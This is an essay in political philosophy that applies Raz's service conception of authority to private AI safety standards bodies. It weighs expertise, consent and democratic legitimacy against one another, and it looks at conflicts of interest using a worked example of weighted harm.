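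Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, discuss an alternative from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who calls authority "second-personal". On his view, a person with authority has the standing to make demands of others and hold them to account, which the stranger in the café lacks. Star and Delmas reject both accounts as starting points and prefer a more minimal idea of authority over action rather than belief.

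A defender of Raz can answer part of the objection. A developer that ignores good advice about biological weapons mostly endangers other people, so it may have a duty to defer to the experts. But it would owe this duty to the people at risk, not to the experts.

The difference between good advice and binding authority affects who can complain when a developer ignores a safety standard. A person the model harms can object that the developer ignored the best judgement available. Even if the standards body was right about the danger, it can object that the developer disobeyed it only if the developer had agreed to follow its decisions or someone with the power to put it in charge had done so. Other developers may also have a complaint if they gave up sales because they relied on everyone following a common rule.

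### The people a rule protects

The hospital patient, who is harmed when criminals misuse a model to shut down computers, differs from the engineer and the rival because the sample clause does not require her to do anything. She can neither obey nor disobey it, so it makes no sense to ask whether she would do better by following it than by judging for herself.

Her safety still counts in Raz's theory, because developers have a duty not to expose her to serious danger. A rule-maker that ignored this duty would not be basing its rule on the reasons that apply to developers. She is like a pedestrian protected by a speed limit for drivers, except that a pedestrian can usually vote for the people who set the limit.

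Suppose control C reduces the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. A better control would reduce it to 1 in a million, but would mean a six-month delay for a model that could help design medicines. The committee knows how well each control works, but it has no special knowledge of how much medical progress people should give up for a tenfold reduction in the remaining risk. If it chooses control C, it still makes that tradeoff on the patient's behalf.

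One could reply that the clause does address her, by directing her to put up with the remaining risk. That description would be fair if the law gave the clause that effect, as Dean Ball's proposal might by removing her negligence claim. She could then say that people should decide this for themselves, even if a committee might decide better. Raz's 2006 condition gives her some support, but he wrote it about individuals, and no individual can decide alone how much risk a whole city faces.

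### What a signature settles

Consent could give a private rule-maker the right to be obeyed, which expertise alone does not. A developer that has signed an industry code can no longer dismiss the industry's forum as an outsider, but it is bound only by what it agreed to. The Seoul signatories kept the right to choose their own thresholds, so they agreed to defer very little to anyone else's judgement. A company that agreed to install whatever version of control C a forum adopts next year would be deferring much more.

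If a company had no real choice about signing, its signature is also weak evidence that it accepts the forum's right to decide. A start-up may sign because the only cloud provider it can afford requires it. Its position is close to that of the bidders who could not avoid the Takeover Panel. The start-up may still have good reasons to follow the code.

One person's signature does not bind everyone. A chief executive can commit the company, and its engineers have agreed through their contracts to follow instructions, but neither can commit a rival company. Nobody has signed for the patient. Even if she once clicked "I agree" to use a chatbot, she accepted terms for her account, not the risk that criminals would use a different model to attack her hospital.

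Requiring the consent of everyone a model puts at risk would be too strict, though. If drivers needed the permission of every pedestrian, one refusal could close a road. People put up with some danger from traffic without formally consenting to it, partly because they can vote out the officials who make the traffic rules. For risks that a whole population shares, a fair public procedure has to replace individual consent.

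### Public authors for public risks

Suppose an elected council and an association of car makers would write equally good traffic codes for a town. On Raz's test, the normal justification thesis, drivers have the same reason to follow either one. Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*, argues that this thesis fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Rondel, in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, similarly thinks that if democratic decisions give people moral reasons to comply, this is partly because of how people made them and not only because of their results. He says that he does not fully argue for this.

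Raz's supporters could say that the residents already have a reason to respect each other's equal say, so a council that acts on a fair vote also helps them act on that reason. This reply brings democracy into Raz's theory and means that a committee of specialists could fail his test even when it knows the most about traffic.

It makes sense to separate the questions in the sample clause. Legislators could decide that developers must keep the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack below 1 in a million, and specialists could then choose a control that achieves this. Regulatory markets divide the work in much the same way.

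The division is not perfectly clean. If a test for capability level H detects 95 per cent of dangerous models, someone has to decide whether missing the other 5 per cent is acceptable. Mueller and Yoo, who favour private standards, concede that technical documents contain choices like this, such as how much risk of discrimination a bias benchmark should tolerate. Legislators cannot settle every such detail, but they can require the specialists to report the ones that affect the public's risk and let an accountable agency change them.

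### Private standards as a second-best choice

Mueller and Yoo would object to comparing private standards with an ideal legislature. An ideal rule-maker would be democratic, expert and quick, but these qualities conflict, since the hearings that make a body accountable also slow it down. They use the economist Harold Demsetz's term "nirvana fallacy" for rejecting a workable arrangement because it falls short of an impossible one. They call private standards the best of the second-best options.

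Their case rests partly on expertise. They report that new AI PhDs can earn up to $800,000, which few agencies can match. Officials also tend to learn about new technology late. The first draft of the EU's AI Act assumed that developers would build each system for a particular use, and lawmakers had to overhaul it after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Standards bodies, by contrast, include people who work on the technology every day.

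Expert standards bodies can still misjudge what will work. Mueller and Yoo describe how the International Organization for Standardization planned an elaborate architecture for computer networks before engineers had tested what worked. Many governments backed the plan, but engineers found it too complicated, and it lost to the simpler protocols that today's internet uses. Expertise is a better reason to follow a standard when the experts who wrote it have tested it.

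Mueller and Yoo admit that companies may dominate private committees, but point out that companies influence governments too. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times more informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency than public interest groups. They also expect the differing interests of chip makers, cloud providers and model developers to stop any one group from controlling a committee. Those differences offer less protection when all of them would profit from an earlier release.

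Mueller and Yoo think public acceptance is necessary. They recommend open committees with support for participants who have little money. Openness alone may not be enough, because a standards body can reach "consensus" without everyone agreeing. In their example, civil society groups make up 15 per cent of the participants and most of them object. The other 85 per cent could still adopt the standard if they had made a genuine effort to resolve the objections. They suggest that a body could prevent this by requiring consensus within each group.

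Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, doubts that good procedure can make up for the wrong rule-maker. His main evidence is social media. Platforms made it much easier to speak and organise, but people still questioned why a few companies should set the rules for public speech. Meta created an Oversight Board that reviews its content decisions and publishes reasons. Abiri thinks such a body can help justify how Meta moderates content, but not Meta's power to do so. He wants rules with serious public effects to come from sources people already accept as legitimate, such as legislatures, agencies and industry codes supervised by a regulator.

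Abiri and Raz use "legitimacy" differently. For Abiri, power is legitimate when the people subject to it widely believe it is rightful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes moral authority from "de facto" authority, which depends on many people believing that a ruler has moral authority and generally obeying. That belief can be mistaken. Abiri cites research in China which found that the outward forms of law made policies, even online censorship, seem more legitimate. A company might therefore win undeserved public confidence through impressive procedures, while a competent committee might never get the confidence it deserves.

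Still, public belief matters to Mueller and Yoo's argument. They expect companies to avoid weak standards because weak standards would provoke a backlash and then regulation. Their reasoning holds only if the public cares who wrote a standard and whose interests it serves, as Abiri says it does.

Their argument is strongest for technical questions, such as how to test control C. Legislators misjudged how developers would build AI systems, and specialists could have helped them avoid that kind of mistake. But this does not mean specialists know better how much danger the public should accept. Speed also matters less for that question, because people do not need to reconsider what risk is acceptable each time a laboratory releases a model.

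Publicly made rules can also leave out people they affect. A model from San Francisco could help criminals attack a hospital in Nairobi, whose patients cannot vote in California. Abiri suggests adding local rules to common ones, since a single global settlement would rarely be recognized everywhere. Kenya could use local rules to control how companies sell the model there, but those rules would not stop criminals elsewhere from using it. A careful international committee might be better for the patients in Nairobi than no protection, although they would have no part in choosing it.

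### Rule-makers who profit from lax rules

Raz's test does not automatically rule out deferring to a committee whose members profit from early releases. A small developer with poor judgement could still do better by following a biased committee of specialists than by deciding for itself. This depends on how much the bias affects the committee's decisions, and in which direction.

Suppose the committee and a small developer each judge 100 models. A dangerous release is ten times as bad as a needless delay.

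| Who decides | Dangerous releases | Needless delays | Total mistakes | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | 12 | 12 | 24 | 132 |
| Profit-seeking committee | 16 | 2 | 18 | 162 |

The committee makes fewer mistakes but does more harm, because most of its mistakes are dangerous releases. The small developer should not defer to it. If the committee made only 10 dangerous releases and 2 needless delays, its weighted harm would fall to 102, and the developer would do better to follow it despite the conflict of interest.

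Raz's example of an arbitrator suggests a stricter answer for some cases. Raz said that the two people in the dispute may ignore the decision if the arbitrator took a bribe. An arbitrator who decided for money did not base the decision on the reasons that applied to the two people, even if the decision was correct. A committee that approved a model to protect its members' bonuses would have the same fault. But a member who stands to gain from a release may still vote on the evidence, just as a surgeon who earns money from operations can honestly recommend one.

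But outsiders can rarely tell which has happened. Raz also required people to be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, where she explains it as the ability to form reliable beliefs about the authority's legitimacy. The condition is demanding for a start-up that needs specialists because it cannot judge the subject itself. Without it, though, the start-up could have a duty to defer to a committee it had no good reason to trust.

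A conflict of interest can undermine a committee's authority even when its judgement is good, because it leaves others with less evidence that the judgement is good. To provide better evidence, the committee could publish its risk forecasts before each release so that others can compare them with what happened. It could also let outside specialists decide a sample of the same cases without seeing its decisions. A record of blocking profitable launches would help too, since a committee that cared only about profit would be unlikely to have one.

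The patient can still object to a committee of developers deciding how much of their own profit to give up for her safety. A neighbour could likewise object if a landowner drew the boundary between their gardens, even if a surveyor later found the line correct. The patient has much less to complain about if the committee only chooses between two controls that protect her equally well.
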